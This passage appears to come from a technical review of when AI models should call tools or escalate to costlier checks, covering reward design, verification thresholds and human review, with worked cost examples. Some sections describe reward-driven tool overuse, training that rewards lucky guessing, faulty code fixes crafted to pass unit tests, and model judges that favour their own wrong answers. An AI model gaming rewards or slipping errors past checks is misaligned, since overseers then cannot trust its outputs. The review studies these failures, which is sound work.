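Wu and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the open models' hidden states to predict need and benefit. The need classifier's AUROC averaged about 68% across six models and three search tasks, and the benefit classifier's averaged about 63%. Need was easier to predict in 13 of the 18 model-task combinations.

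Whether a model can answer a question depends on the model and the question, and both have shaped the hidden state by the time the model has read the prompt. The benefit of searching also depends on which pages the search engine will return and how the model will use them, and neither is known yet. Adding a description of the tool to the prompt did not reliably help, since "searches the web for current information" doesn't indicate that a search for "Sky Blue" will return football clubs.

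Predicting when a model needs a tool can lower its score if the model uses the tool badly. Mistral solved 52% of the word problems without the calculator and 28% when forced to use it. When it decided for itself, it used the calculator on only 5% of the problems and scored 51%. The need classifier correctly predicted that Mistral would struggle, but it sent 43% of the problems to the calculator, which lowered the score to 43%. Similarly, on users' questions, the classifier raised GPT-OSS's search rate from 38% to 68% and lowered its score from 0.57 to 0.50.

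The classifier was better at rationing searches. When searches were limited to 40% of the entities, it raised Gemma 3's score from 0.67 to 0.71 and Qwen3-30B-Instruct's from 0.74 to 0.78. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because it ranked all 500 entities before any searches were made. The model saw them one at a time, and the researchers counted only the searches it made before reaching the limit. If a model searches almost every time, the entities it searches for before that point are close to a random sample.

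Most models overspent even when Wu and colleagues gave them the price per call and the number of calls left. When the models had to work out the number left themselves, they failed to regulate their calls at all.

### Giving the model the odds

A model may choose badly because it lacks the probabilities or because it can't reason with them. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Calibrate-Then-Act* by writing the probabilities into the prompt.

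In their question-answering task, a right answer earns 1 if the model answers at once and γ if it retrieves a document first, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The model should therefore retrieve when

γ × (accuracy after retrieval) ≥ accuracy now

If γ is 0.5 and the model is right 58% of the time after retrieval, it should retrieve whenever its chance of being right unaided is below 29%.

Ding and colleagues first asked Qwen3-8B to state its confidence in answering each question in PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects. They then corrected these figures with isotonic regression, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. The model answered only 22.6% of the test questions correctly without retrieval, so its stated confidence must have averaged around 84% before the correction.

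They also built a toy version of Pandora's problem. One of three boxes holds a prize, and the model knows the discount factor γ. On each turn it can look inside a box, which multiplies the eventual reward by γ, or commit to a box and end the game.

| Qwen3-8B | Games played optimally | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
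| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Optimal policy | 100% | 0.649 |

The model in the second row had no information about which box was most likely, so the rise from 23% to 94% is less impressive than it looks. The third row is more informative. When the model had no room to reason, giving it the probabilities raised the share of games it played optimally only from 11% to 20% and did not raise its average reward, so it needed both the probabilities and room to reason to play well.

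The paper states the optimal policy for this game as a short rule: commit if the likeliest box has a probability above γ, and otherwise look inside it. The first half is right. A look multiplies the reward by γ, so no plan that starts with one can earn more than γ. The second half fails when there are three boxes or more. Suppose that three boxes are equally likely and γ is 0.35. The best probability is 0.333, just under the discount, so the rule says to look. A look finds the prize a third of the time. Otherwise two boxes remain, and the best move is to guess, with a 50% chance of being right. The expected reward is

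0.35 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 0.233

whereas committing at once earns 0.333. With three equal boxes, looking first pays only if γ is above 0.5. The short rule goes wrong because it treats a look as if it always led to the prize, which is true only when two boxes are left. Fortunately, the paper's appendix gives the correct calculation, which works backwards from the last box, and Ding and colleagues graded the games against that version. The 94% stands.

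On real questions, the same treatment achieved much less:

| Policy on 1,000 PopQA questions | Retrieved | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model chooses, no probabilities | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model chooses, with probabilities | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

A difference of 0.010 is about the size of the sampling error in either average, so it could be due to chance. Ding and colleagues drew γ at random between 0.1 and 0.65 for each question. If every question had the average chance of success, 22.6% unaided and 57.8% with a document, the best policy based on γ alone would be to retrieve whenever γ was above 0.39, and its average reward would be about 0.26. The model without probabilities did better than that. It seems to have followed a crude rule, answering when it could produce a plausible name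 and searching when it couldn't. That rule uses information about the question, which a policy based on γ alone ignores.

Better calibration may have added little because figures can be calibrated without distinguishing easier questions from harder ones, as with the constant signal in the first section. The estimate of accuracy after retrieval was a single average for all questions, so the model had information about its need for retrieval but not about how the benefit varied between questions.

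Giving a model probabilities can also lower its performance if they are wrong. In a third task, the model had to load a data file of unknown format, and could either test its assumptions first or simply run its code. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to test every file first, whatever the penalty for testing. When the prompt included probabilities from a small classifier that guessed the format from the file's name, the trained model sometimes ran its code immediately, and the average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268. When Ding and colleagues replaced those probabilities with confident wrong ones, the reward fell to 0.203. Telling the model that all formats were equally likely earned 0.251, so an operator with a poor estimator would do better to supply equal probabilities.

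### Why rewarding right answers breeds tool calls

Developers usually teach tool use by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer and nothing else. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, explain why this leads to too many calls. Let R be the reward for a right answer, ΔP the increase in the probability of a right answer from using the tool, ΔC the extra cost and λ the weight that training puts on cost. A call then raises the expected reward if

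ΔP > (λ/R) × ΔC

If the reward ignores cost, λ is zero and so is the right-hand side. A call that raises the chance of success by one in ten thousand is then worth making, and so are ten more like it. A model that makes all these calls is responding sensibly to that reward.

Zeng and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-7B, which could run Python code while solving competition mathematics. Its calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during training. They also tested six commercial and large open models on school mathematics, counting a problem as easy for a model if the model usually solved it unaided and hard otherwise. The models made almost as many calls on easy problems (0.53 on average) as on hard ones (0.58).

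Access to Python lowered accuracy on the easy problems from 93.2% to 86.4% and raised it on the hard ones from 16.4% to 46.0%. Part of this pattern comes from how the problems were split, because some were classed as easy only because the model was lucky, and its accuracy on those would fall on a second attempt with or without Python.

The obvious remedy is to charge for calls. Zeng and colleagues continued the training with a reward of −1 for a wrong answer and

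1 − 0.05 × (number of calls)

for a right one, except that the right answer with the fewest calls kept the full reward. With at most 16 calls allowed, even the most extravagant right answer earned 0.2, far more than a wrong one. For a problem that the model nearly always solves, a first call has to add about 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success to pay for itself.

| Model and reward | School mathematics | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
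|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, right answers only | 92.3%, 2.2 calls | 40.0%, 4.5 calls | 23.3%, 8.6 calls |
| 7B, calls priced | 92.4%, 0.3 calls | 35.8%, 2.3 calls | 24.2%, 2.5 calls |
| 32B, right answers only | 94.1%, 0.5 calls | 56.9%, 3.2 calls | 54.7%, 4.1 calls |
| 32B, calls priced | 94.9%, 0.1 calls | 59.2%, 1.5 calls | 53.3%, 1.7 calls |

Most of the calls evidently made no difference. The smaller model scored four points lower on AIME 2024, but that set has only 30 competition problems, so the drop is little more than one problem and is weak evidence of harm. These results come from using a Python interpreter for mathematics, where a model can often do the same work without the tool, but it cannot work out a missing fact that way.

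### Prices that depend on the question

Charging the same price everywhere can go badly wrong when some questions need the tool much more than others. Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Translate-R1*, trained Qwen3-4B on questions in 22 languages and gave it a translator to call. The model reads French well and Hausa poorly, so it should translate one and not the other. They compared several rewards, where r is the ordinary reward for the answer and n is the number of calls:

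- No price: r.
- Flat penalty: r − λn, whether or not the answer is right.
- Gated penalty: r − λw for right answers, but only if at least K of the model's unaided attempts at that question were also right. Otherwise the reward is r.

In the gated version, w is the attempt's tool cost relative to the average among right answers to the same question, so right answers below the average gain in total what those above it lose. All penalties in the table used λ = 0.1. "High-resource" languages are those with plenty of text online, and tool use is a percentage of the two-call maximum.

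| Training | Low-resource questions | Tool use | High-resource questions | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 1.4% | 82.3% | 0% |
| No price | 76.0% | 66.2% | 82.3% | 77.2% |
| Flat penalty | 48.7% | 1.4% | 82.0% | 0.3% |
| Gated penalty | 74.5% | 47.5% | 80.7% | 19.7% |

When there was no penalty for translating, the model learned to translate high-resource questions most of the time, which gained it nothing. A flat penalty made it stop translating altogether, so it missed all the gains available on low-resource questions.

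The model trained with the flat penalty translated too rarely to maximize its own reward. On low-resource questions, translating as often as the model trained without a penalty adds 27 points of accuracy and would incur at most 13 points in penalties. The penalized model therefore received much less reward than it could have.

Jayarao and colleagues attribute the failure of penalties without a gate to lucky answers. In this kind of training, the model tries each question several times and learns from the differences among its attempts. The questions were multiple-choice, so with four options a model that guesses at random is still right about a quarter of the time, and there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight guesses is right. A correct guess made without a tool looks like an efficient success, so training pushes the model towards guessing. A gate that required six of the eight attempts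 to be right would open only 0.4% of the time for a model that guesses, but 96% of the time for one that is right on 90% of its attempts. (The figures of eight and six are illustrative.) The gate can therefore separate a language the model handles well, such as French, from one it handles poorly, such as Hausa, without any information about which language is being used.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, applied a similar idea to search, where a question may need two searches but not five. During training, the model attempts each question both with and without access to the search engine. The reward for an attempt with n searches starts from its F1 score. If the answer is completely right, it becomes one of the following:

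- F1 − αn, if enough of the attempts without search were right. Every search counts as waste.
- F1 − α × max(0, n − n_min), if no attempt without search was right but some with search were. Here n_min is the number of searches in the shortest successful attempt, and only searches beyond it cost anything.
- F1, if the attempts settle neither point.

Which questions need a search changes as the model learns. In one of Tang and colleagues' training runs, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3% in 200 steps, so a list of questions that needed a search, drawn up at the start, would soon have been out of date. A fixed penalty on searches made that model stop searching and eventually caused its training to collapse. SAAS delays its penalties, rewarding only accuracy until accuracy stops improving.

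Averaged over seven sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B with SAAS reached 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question. Search-R1, a widely used method that rewards only the final answer, reached 42.9% with 1.25 searches. HiPRAG, which scores each search separately, was slightly more accurate than SAAS, at 49.8%, but used 2.19 searches. One weakness of SAAS is that n_min depends on a single attempt. If the model searched once, found nothing and guessed right, SAAS would treat one search as sufficient and penalize more careful attempts for searching further.

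Developers can also discourage useless calls without penalizing every call. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, train a second component, a *critic*, to estimate the probability that the model will end up with the right answer. Each step gets credit equal to the change in that estimate. Suppose the estimate starts at 30%, rises to 70% when the search results arrive, and drops to 60% after the model takes poor notes on them. If the final answer is right, the search gets +0.4, the notes −0.1 and the answer +0.4. A reward for the final answer alone would have reinforced the bad notes along with the good search. On an easy question, the estimate is already high and the search doesn't raise it, so the search gets no credit, or negative credit if the results are distracting.

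On questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer unaided, this method used tools 53% less often than Search-R1 and was 9.8 points more accurate. The critic recognised those questions with an AUROC of 93%. Wu and colleagues' classifiers scored far lower, but they were tested on different questions and had much less training.

### Does a search price teach a model to abstain?

In *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models* (2025), Mustafa Omer Gul, Claire Cardie and Tanya Goyal argue that a model penalized for each search will search only when it doubts its own answer. An operator could therefore remove the search tool and treat every search request as "I don't know". Their method, MASH, does not need a list of questions that the model should decline. They report that it separated answerable from unanswerable questions about as well as methods built for abstention.

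The claim holds under a condition that is easy to miss. Let p be the chance that the unaided answer is right, q the chance after a search and c the price of searching, with a right answer worth 1. The model does best to answer unaided if

p ≥ q − c

If search succeeds 80% of the time and carries a penalty of 0.3, the model follows Chow's rule and answers when it is at least 50% sure. A request for a search then means roughly what Gul and colleagues say it means.

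But the threshold depends on q, the chance that a search succeeds, as well as on the search penalty c. If a question is so obscure that a search would succeed only 20% of the time, q − c is −0.1 and the model should guess, even if it has no idea. It should also guess on a question that nobody can answer, such as who will win the 2030 World Cup, because a search would lose 0.3 and find nothing, while a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer. Training with this penalty therefore discourages guessing only on questions where a search would help. In a medical or legal setting, the other questions may be the worst ones to guess on.

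The threshold also can't exceed q, even with no penalty for searching. If the search engine succeeds 80% of the time, no search penalty will produce a model that answers only when it is 95% sure. An operator who needs that much caution has to penalise wrong answers directly or reward abstention, as in the confidence targets discussed earlier. Changing the search penalty also means retraining the model, whereas anyone can adjust a threshold on a confidence signal.

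### The case for rewarding effort

All these methods assume that the model searches too much. On hard research tasks, it may instead give up too early, and penalizing each search would make that worse.

The danger is greatest when the penalty also applies to failed attempts. Suppose that a task takes ten searches, each penalised by 0.1, that success earns 1, and that a model early in training succeeds on 30% of its full attempts. A full attempt earns 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7 on average, while answering without searching always fails and earns 0. Training will therefore favour not searching, and a model that has stopped will never get the practice that would have made searching worthwhile. A developer who wants a capable research agent might reasonably give a small reward for searching instead, at least at first.

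Zeng and colleagues and Tang and colleagues avoid the worst of this by applying the penalty only to attempts that succeed. Tang and colleagues' first stage, which doesn't penalize searches, is a milder form of the same concession. Neither group goes as far as rewarding effort, which a model could exploit by running searches it doesn't need. Rewarding only searches that turn up new and relevant evidence would be safer, but someone would have to judge the evidence.

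Comparing SAAS with HiPRAG gives a rough idea of how much extra searching improves accuracy. Across all seven question sets, HiPRAG made 1.22 more searches per question than SAAS and its accuracy was 1.1 percentage points higher, which works out to about 110 extra searches for each additional correct answer. On Natural Questions alone, its accuracy was 8.2 points higher, or about 15 extra searches for each additional correct answer. If a search costs one cent, 110 searches cost $1.10, which is worth paying to catch a drug interaction but not to settle a casual argument.

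### Ordering medical tests on a budget

A medical check can cost thousands of dollars, so choosing which checks to run matters more than it does for web search. Microsoft's MAI-DxO is designed to make that choice. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game. The player starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A second model has the full case file and provides only what the player asks for. Each visit and test adds to the bill, at prices based on those of American hospitals.

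MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one picks the tests that would best distinguish among them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests that would change little, and one checks the others' work. The panel then decides whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis, making the value-of-information comparison through discussion, without an explicit formula.

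| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The second and third rows both use o3. On its own, o3 ordered tests as if they were free, much like the models trained only on right answers. The panel cut the cost by about 70% with no loss of accuracy. The comparison with physicians is less fair, because they had to work without colleagues, search engines or reference books, which no doctor facing such a case would do.

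In the last two rows, the more thorough version spent $4,788 more per patient and got 5.6% more of the diagnoses right, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That may be worth spending on a treatable cancer, but it plainly isn't for a condition that will clear up by itself. The panel has no figure for the harm of a wrong diagnosis that would let it distinguish the two cases. The dollar amounts also exclude the pain and risk of the tests.

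Patients described in journal case reports nearly always have a serious illness, so these cases favor a system that keeps ordering tests. A fuller evaluation of whether the system avoids unnecessary spending would include patients who turn out to be well, for whom ordering no tests is often the right decision.

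## Using cheap checks to decide when to buy expensive ones

An operator can check a model's draft answers the way doctors often test patients, starting with a cheap test and ordering an expensive one only if the first result is unclear. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of check. A *weak check* is fast, cheap and fallible, such as a second model that grades the draft or a program that runs a piece of code on a few inputs. It returns a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the chance that the draft is right. A *strong check* is slow or expensive, such as a laboratory experiment or a pharmacist working through the whole case, and the operator treats its result as the standard of correctness.

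Kiyani and colleagues also treat agreement among a model's own samples as a weak check. Strictly speaking, this agreement is a confidence signal, but the mathematics is the same.

### Two thresholds

Once the operator has a weak score w, there are three options: accept the draft, reject it or buy the strong check. Suppose that the score is calibrated, so a draft with score w is right with probability w. Write c for the price of the strong check, L for the cost of accepting a wrong draft and M for the cost of rejecting a right one. The expected costs are:

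- Accept: (1 − w)L
- Reject: wM
- Strong check: c

The strong check is assumed never to be wrong, so its only cost is its price, c. The best policy is to accept if the score w is above 1 − c/L, reject if it is below c/M, and buy the strong check in between, because accepting and rejecting have a lower expected loss than checking only in those outer ranges. The threshold for accepting is Chow's rule with the price of the check in place of the cost of abstaining. If the check is so expensive that c/M exceeds 1 − c/L, the operator should never buy it.

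Averaged over all drafts, the expected cost is

E[min{c, (1 − w)L, wM}]

Suppose a pharmacist's review costs 6, accepting a wrong draft costs 100, and rejecting a correct one costs 20. The thresholds are then 30% and 94%.

| Weak score | Share of drafts | Accept | Reject | Strong check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50% | 2 | 19.6 | 6 | Accept, 2 |
| 70% | 30% | 30 | 14 | 6 | Strong check, 6 |
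| 10% | 20% | 90 | 2 | 6 | Reject, 2 |

The average cost per draft is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.2, compared with 6 for reviewing every draft, so the weak check is worth using if it costs less than 2.8 per draft.

These scores average 72%. A weak check that returned 72% for every draft would be calibrated but useless, like the constant signal in the first section. Accepting a draft would cost 28 on average, rejecting it 14.4 and reviewing it 6, so the operator would review every draft. Such a check lacks what Kiyani and colleagues call *sharpness*, meaning how often the scores are close to 0 or 1.

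The formula includes no penalty for rejecting a wrong draft. That suits a system that writes another draft after a rejection, but it understates the harm to a patient who is left with no answer.

### Selective Strong Verification

Operators seldom know whether a weak score is calibrated. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Selective Strong Verification (SSV), doesn't need it to be, because it learns the two thresholds during use. The operator sets a limit α on the share of wrong drafts that the system accepts without a strong check, and a limit β on the share of right drafts that it rejects without one. For each draft:

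1. The system obtains the weak score.
2. If the score lies between the two thresholds, the system runs the strong check.
3. If the score is above the upper threshold, the system accepts the draft, but with a small probability it runs the strong check anyway. It treats scores below the lower threshold in the same way, except that it normally rejects them.
4. Whenever it runs the strong check, it follows the verdict.
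5. It then adjusts a threshold. After a wrong draft, the upper threshold rises by η(1 − α)/q if the score was above it, and otherwise falls by ηα/q. Here η is a step size and q is the probability that the system would have checked that draft. After a right draft, the lower threshold moves in the mirror-image way, using β.

With α at 5% and the same q for both, a wrong draft that scores above the upper threshold raises it 19 times as much as a wrong draft that scores below lowers it. The threshold therefore settles where about one wrong draft in 20 scores above it. Dividing by q corrects for unseen errors. If the system checks one in ten of the drafts it would have accepted, each error it finds represents about ten.

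The random checks in step 3 are necessary because the system otherwise has no way to detect errors in the drafts it accepts. If an update made the weak check score almost every draft at 99%, the system would accept them all, run no strong checks and fail to detect that errors had risen.

SSV's guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, even one that changes over time. After N wrong drafts, the share accepted without a strong check is at most α plus

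(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq)

with probability 1 − δ, where q is now the smallest probability of a random check. With random checks on one draft in ten, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this allowance is 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong drafts and 3 points after 100,000. Few operators would see enough errors for the guarantee to mean much. The algorithm did far better than its guarantee in the experiments, where a 5% limit on mathematics problems produced error rates between 4.3% and 5.3%.

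The guarantee is an average over all cases. If a tenth of the wrong drafts are about new drugs, a system could accept half of those and no other wrong drafts, and still meet a 5% limit. The theorem also doesn't limit how many strong checks the system uses.

Kiyani and colleagues tested SSV on small Sudoku puzzles, which the model filled in one digit at a time:

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
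|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| SSV, limits of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| SSV, limits of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| SSV, limits of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| SSV, limits of 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With limits of 1%, SSV solved almost as many puzzles as checking every digit, with 46% fewer strong checks. The first 1.24 checks per puzzle raised the share of puzzles solved by 5.4 percentage points. Going from 2.87 checks to 5.32 raised it by only 1.1 points, less than half a point per check.

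Savings were smaller on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. SSV solved 60% of them with 2 strong checks per problem, while checking everything solved 63.5% with 2.8. The weak scores were less decisive on these problems, with an average distance of 0.36 from the midpoint of 0.5, compared with 0.47 on easy problems. *Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests that better models may not remove this difficulty, because stronger models' errors are harder for verifiers to detect.

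### Choosing how thoroughly to check

A weak check that works well on easy cases may fail on hard ones. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) introduces OMVV, which extends SSV to a pool of weak checks. For each draft, OMVV picks one weak check at random, favouring those that have so far cost less and agreed more often with the strong check. Each weak check has its own pair of thresholds.

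The tests used a pool of two small models, which cost 10% and 20% as much as a strong check. On MATH, the chance of choosing the cheaper model fell from 55% on easy problems to 19% on hard ones. On 200 logic puzzles, OMVV reached 85.5% accuracy, while SSV reached 75.0% with one model alone and 72.5% with the other. OMVV's total checking cost was also slightly lower.

Choosing between the two models may account for only part of that gain. OMVV also uses the share of the generator's other drafts that agree with the current one. The single-model versions apparently had no such signal, and they needed one because the small models gave wrong answers an average score of about 0.83 on MATH. On the logic puzzles, the single-model versions also accepted 56% and 84% of the wrong drafts despite a limit of 20%, which shows how weak SSV's guarantee is on a short run.

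Jenq and Shen (2026), in *BudgetVerify*, use a trained classifier instead of thresholds to decide how thoroughly to check answers about company accounts. It chooses among three tiers:

- No check.
- A light check, in which the model keeps the draft unless it finds an obvious slip, such as a figure copied from the wrong year.
- A full check, in which the model solves the problem again without seeing the draft, a calculator does the arithmetic, and the system compares the results.

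To train the classifier, Jenq and Shen ran all three tiers on 6,251 questions. They labelled each question with the tier that scored highest on correctness (1 or 0) minus λ times the token cost. If no tier could fix a draft, the label was "no check", however doubtful the draft looked, so the classifier learned to predict whether a check would help rather than whether the draft was wrong. It used only clues available before any check, such as a draft that gives dollars when the question asks for a percentage.

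Across six models, the classifiers approached the accuracy of the full check with fewer tokens. In some settings they matched or beat it, perhaps because the full check had changed some right answers to wrong ones. However, for each model, Jenq and Shen trained about a hundred classifiers and plotted a curve of the best results on the test questions, but compared it with only three fixed policies, so some of the classifiers' lead over those policies is luck.

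### When the same score means different things

A single threshold works best if a given score means the same chance of being right in every case. For example, drafts that score 80% might be right 95% of the time when the drug is old but only 55% of the time when it is new. The score could then be calibrated overall but too low for old drugs and too high for new ones.

*Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (Yang, 2026) compared two policies for this problem. ("Heteroskedastic" here means that the signal's quality varies between groups.) Three models wrote short programs for the MBPP problem set, and two of them also solved MATH problems. The budget covered 20% of the cost of checking every answer. One policy ranked all answers by doubt divided by the expected cost of a check. The other divided the answers into four groups by that cost and gave each group its own threshold.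 The table shows the percentage of checked answers that were wrong, so higher is better.

| Task and model | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 66.1% | +5.1 |
| MBPP, LLaMA3-8B | 68.6% | 83.7% | +15.1 |
| MBPP, GPT-4o-mini | 54.5% | 61.0% | +6.5 |
| MATH, Qwen3-8B | 38.4% | 30.8% | −7.6 |
| MATH, LLaMA3-8B | 77.4% | 75.8% | −1.6 |

This measure can make a small saving look large. Yang's breakdown for Qwen3 on MBPP implies that both policies found about 64 errors in 500 programs. The policy with separate thresholds needed about 101 checks instead of 107, but fewer of them were in the cheapest group and more were in the most expensive one, so it may have saved no money.

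Yang recommends that the operator label some past cases before setting a separate threshold for each group. The operator then uses separate thresholds only if the signal's quality and the error rate differ enough between groups, and if separate thresholds do no worse than a shared one on the labeled cases. This rule kept most of the gains from separate thresholds on MBPP and avoided the losses on MATH.

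### Escalating to a stronger model

The expensive step can also be a second model that answers the question from scratch. Tariq and Guinan (2026), in *Routing Beyond Task Categories*, tested this on multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. Their budget was $0.678 per 1,000 questions, slightly more than the cost of using Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 model for every question. They fixed every policy in the table before collecting answers to 144 new questions, which is good protection against choosing a winner after seeing the results.

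| Policy | Right, of 144 | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku for every question | 85 | $0.637 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna for a random 5%, Haiku for the rest | 85.05 (expected) | $0.647 |
| Choose a model from the question | 86 | $0.638 |
| Read Haiku's answer, then decide | 87 | $0.649 |
| Send all of Haiku's nonanswers to Luna | 92 | $0.710 |
| Sonnet 5.5 for every question | 99 | $7.858 |

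The best policy within the budget used Haiku's answer to decide whether to escalate. It beat the random mixture by 1.35 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 3.47, so the difference could be due to chance. The policy escalated only four questions, all of which Haiku had abstained on or refused to answer, and escalation produced correct answers to two of them.

The simple rule escalated all 16 nonanswers and turned seven of them into right answers. This couldn't lower the score, because a nonanswer already scores zero. Tariq and Guinan later calculated that escalating nonanswers at random, just often enough to use the whole budget, would have produced 88.9 right answers on average. That is more than the trained policy produced, although the trained policy used less of the budget.

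The full rule exceeded the budget by about 5%, but its seven extra right answers cost about one cent in total. The fixed budget therefore ruled it out, even though a value-of-information comparison would have favored it for almost any use.

### When the strong check is wrong

The two-threshold rule treats the strong check as infallible, but most strong checks make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of automatic verifiers and report several kinds of error:

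- Reference answers can be wrong. This affects 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming test.
- Unit tests can pass bad code. For 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, an automated attacker found a faulty fix that passed.
- Rigid rules can reject right answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed only in language, formatting or notation.
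- A formal proof can establish the wrong statement. The proof checker Lean confirms that a proof matches its formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

Language models are questionable as strong checks. GPT-4o was the strong check in two of Hajihashemi and Shen's four tests, including the one on MATH. One model that Gupta and Joshi cite accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Human reviewers also make mistakes, especially when tired, as the next section explains.

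In the worked example, suppose the pharmacist passes 10% of wrong drafts. A review then costs 6 + (1 − w) × 0.1 × 100, or 16 − 10w. The upper threshold falls only from 94% to 93%, but the lower one rises from 30% to 53%. Because the reviewer might pass a wrong draft, rejecting drafts with w between 30% and 53% now costs less than reviewing them. The average cost per draft rises from 3.2 to 4.1.

SSV does not protect against such mistakes, because it measures its errors by the strong check's verdicts. Out of 1,000 wrong drafts, this pharmacist would recognise 900. With α at 5%, SSV may accept 45 of those and all 100 that the pharmacist would pass, for a total of 145. That is almost three times the 50 that the operator thought the limit allowed.

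A cheap check sometimes exposes an error in a stronger one. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes reference answers generated by the reference program itself, so comparing the program with those answers always showed perfect agreement. An error in the timing of a simulated scan was discovered only when three language models produced identical logs that disagreed with the reference.

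### When two checks share a blind spot

If a weak check and a strong check each pass 10% of wrong drafts, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of wrong drafts get past both. If the strong check repeats 60% of the weak check's mistakes, 6% get past both. SSV's random strong checks can't reveal these errors, because the strong check passes them too.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often language models repeat a fast classifier's mistakes. They compared two classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with language models that graded the same essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's, compared with the 50.3% expected if their mistakes were independent. Some of these may not be true errors, because most of the judges rated work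 lower than people did and may have shared a stricter standard.

Sending the classifier's doubtful cases to a language model improved accuracy only slightly. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. It mainly saved money, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers.

Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The problem is worse when a model checks its own answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to questions about medical images without being told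 which model had written them, and each accepted its own wrong answers more readily than the others'. BudgetVerify used the same model to write and check each answer, so it was vulnerable to this bias.

More encouragingly, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. This low overlap doesn't prove that the errors are independent, though. Two judges that each erred independently on a fifth of cases would both be wrong on 11% of the cases that either got wrong. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems that reviewers found in the same work. The overlap was 52.2% for two reviews by the same model and 37–46% for reviews by different models, so a different model does find some new problems.

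Checks that work in different ways may be better than two similar judges. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) compared two signals on 198 graduate-level science questions. One was whether eight sampled answers all agreed. The other was whether the first model kept its answer when a second model, Haiku 4.5, challenged its argument, and Haiku 4.5 then accepted that argument.

| Which signal was confident | Questions | Accuracy of the majority answer |
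|---|---|---|
| Both | 107 | 96.3% |
| Agreement only | 35 | 77.1% |
| Challenge only | 22 | 72.7% |
| Neither | 34 | 55.9% |

The eight samples agreed on a wrong answer 12 times, and the challenge flagged eight of those. But the challenge only helps if the challenger is competent in the subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the answers that Haiku accepted were right only 15.2% of the time, about seven percentage points below the rest. A two-threshold rule using that signal would have accepted the less accurate group and sent the other for review.

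## When to send a case to a person

A human reviewer is usually the strongest check available, but reviewers can be wrong, and their mistakes change which cases are worth sending.

Let r be the probability that the model's answer is wrong, L the error cost, c the price of a review and a the probability that the reviewer decides correctly. Using the model's answer has an expected cost of rL. Deferring costs c for the review and (1 − a)L for the reviewer's own mistakes, so it is cheaper when rL > c + (1 − a)L. Dividing by L gives

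r > c/L + (1 − a)

If a review costs 1% as much as an error and the reviewer is right 95% of the time, a case is worth sending to review when the model's chance of being wrong is above 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. With a perfect reviewer this threshold would be 0.01, so most of it comes from the reviewer's mistakes. Even a free reviewer would do more harm than good on a case where the model has a 4% chance of being wrong. This is Chow's rule with the full expected cost of review in place of the cost of abstaining.

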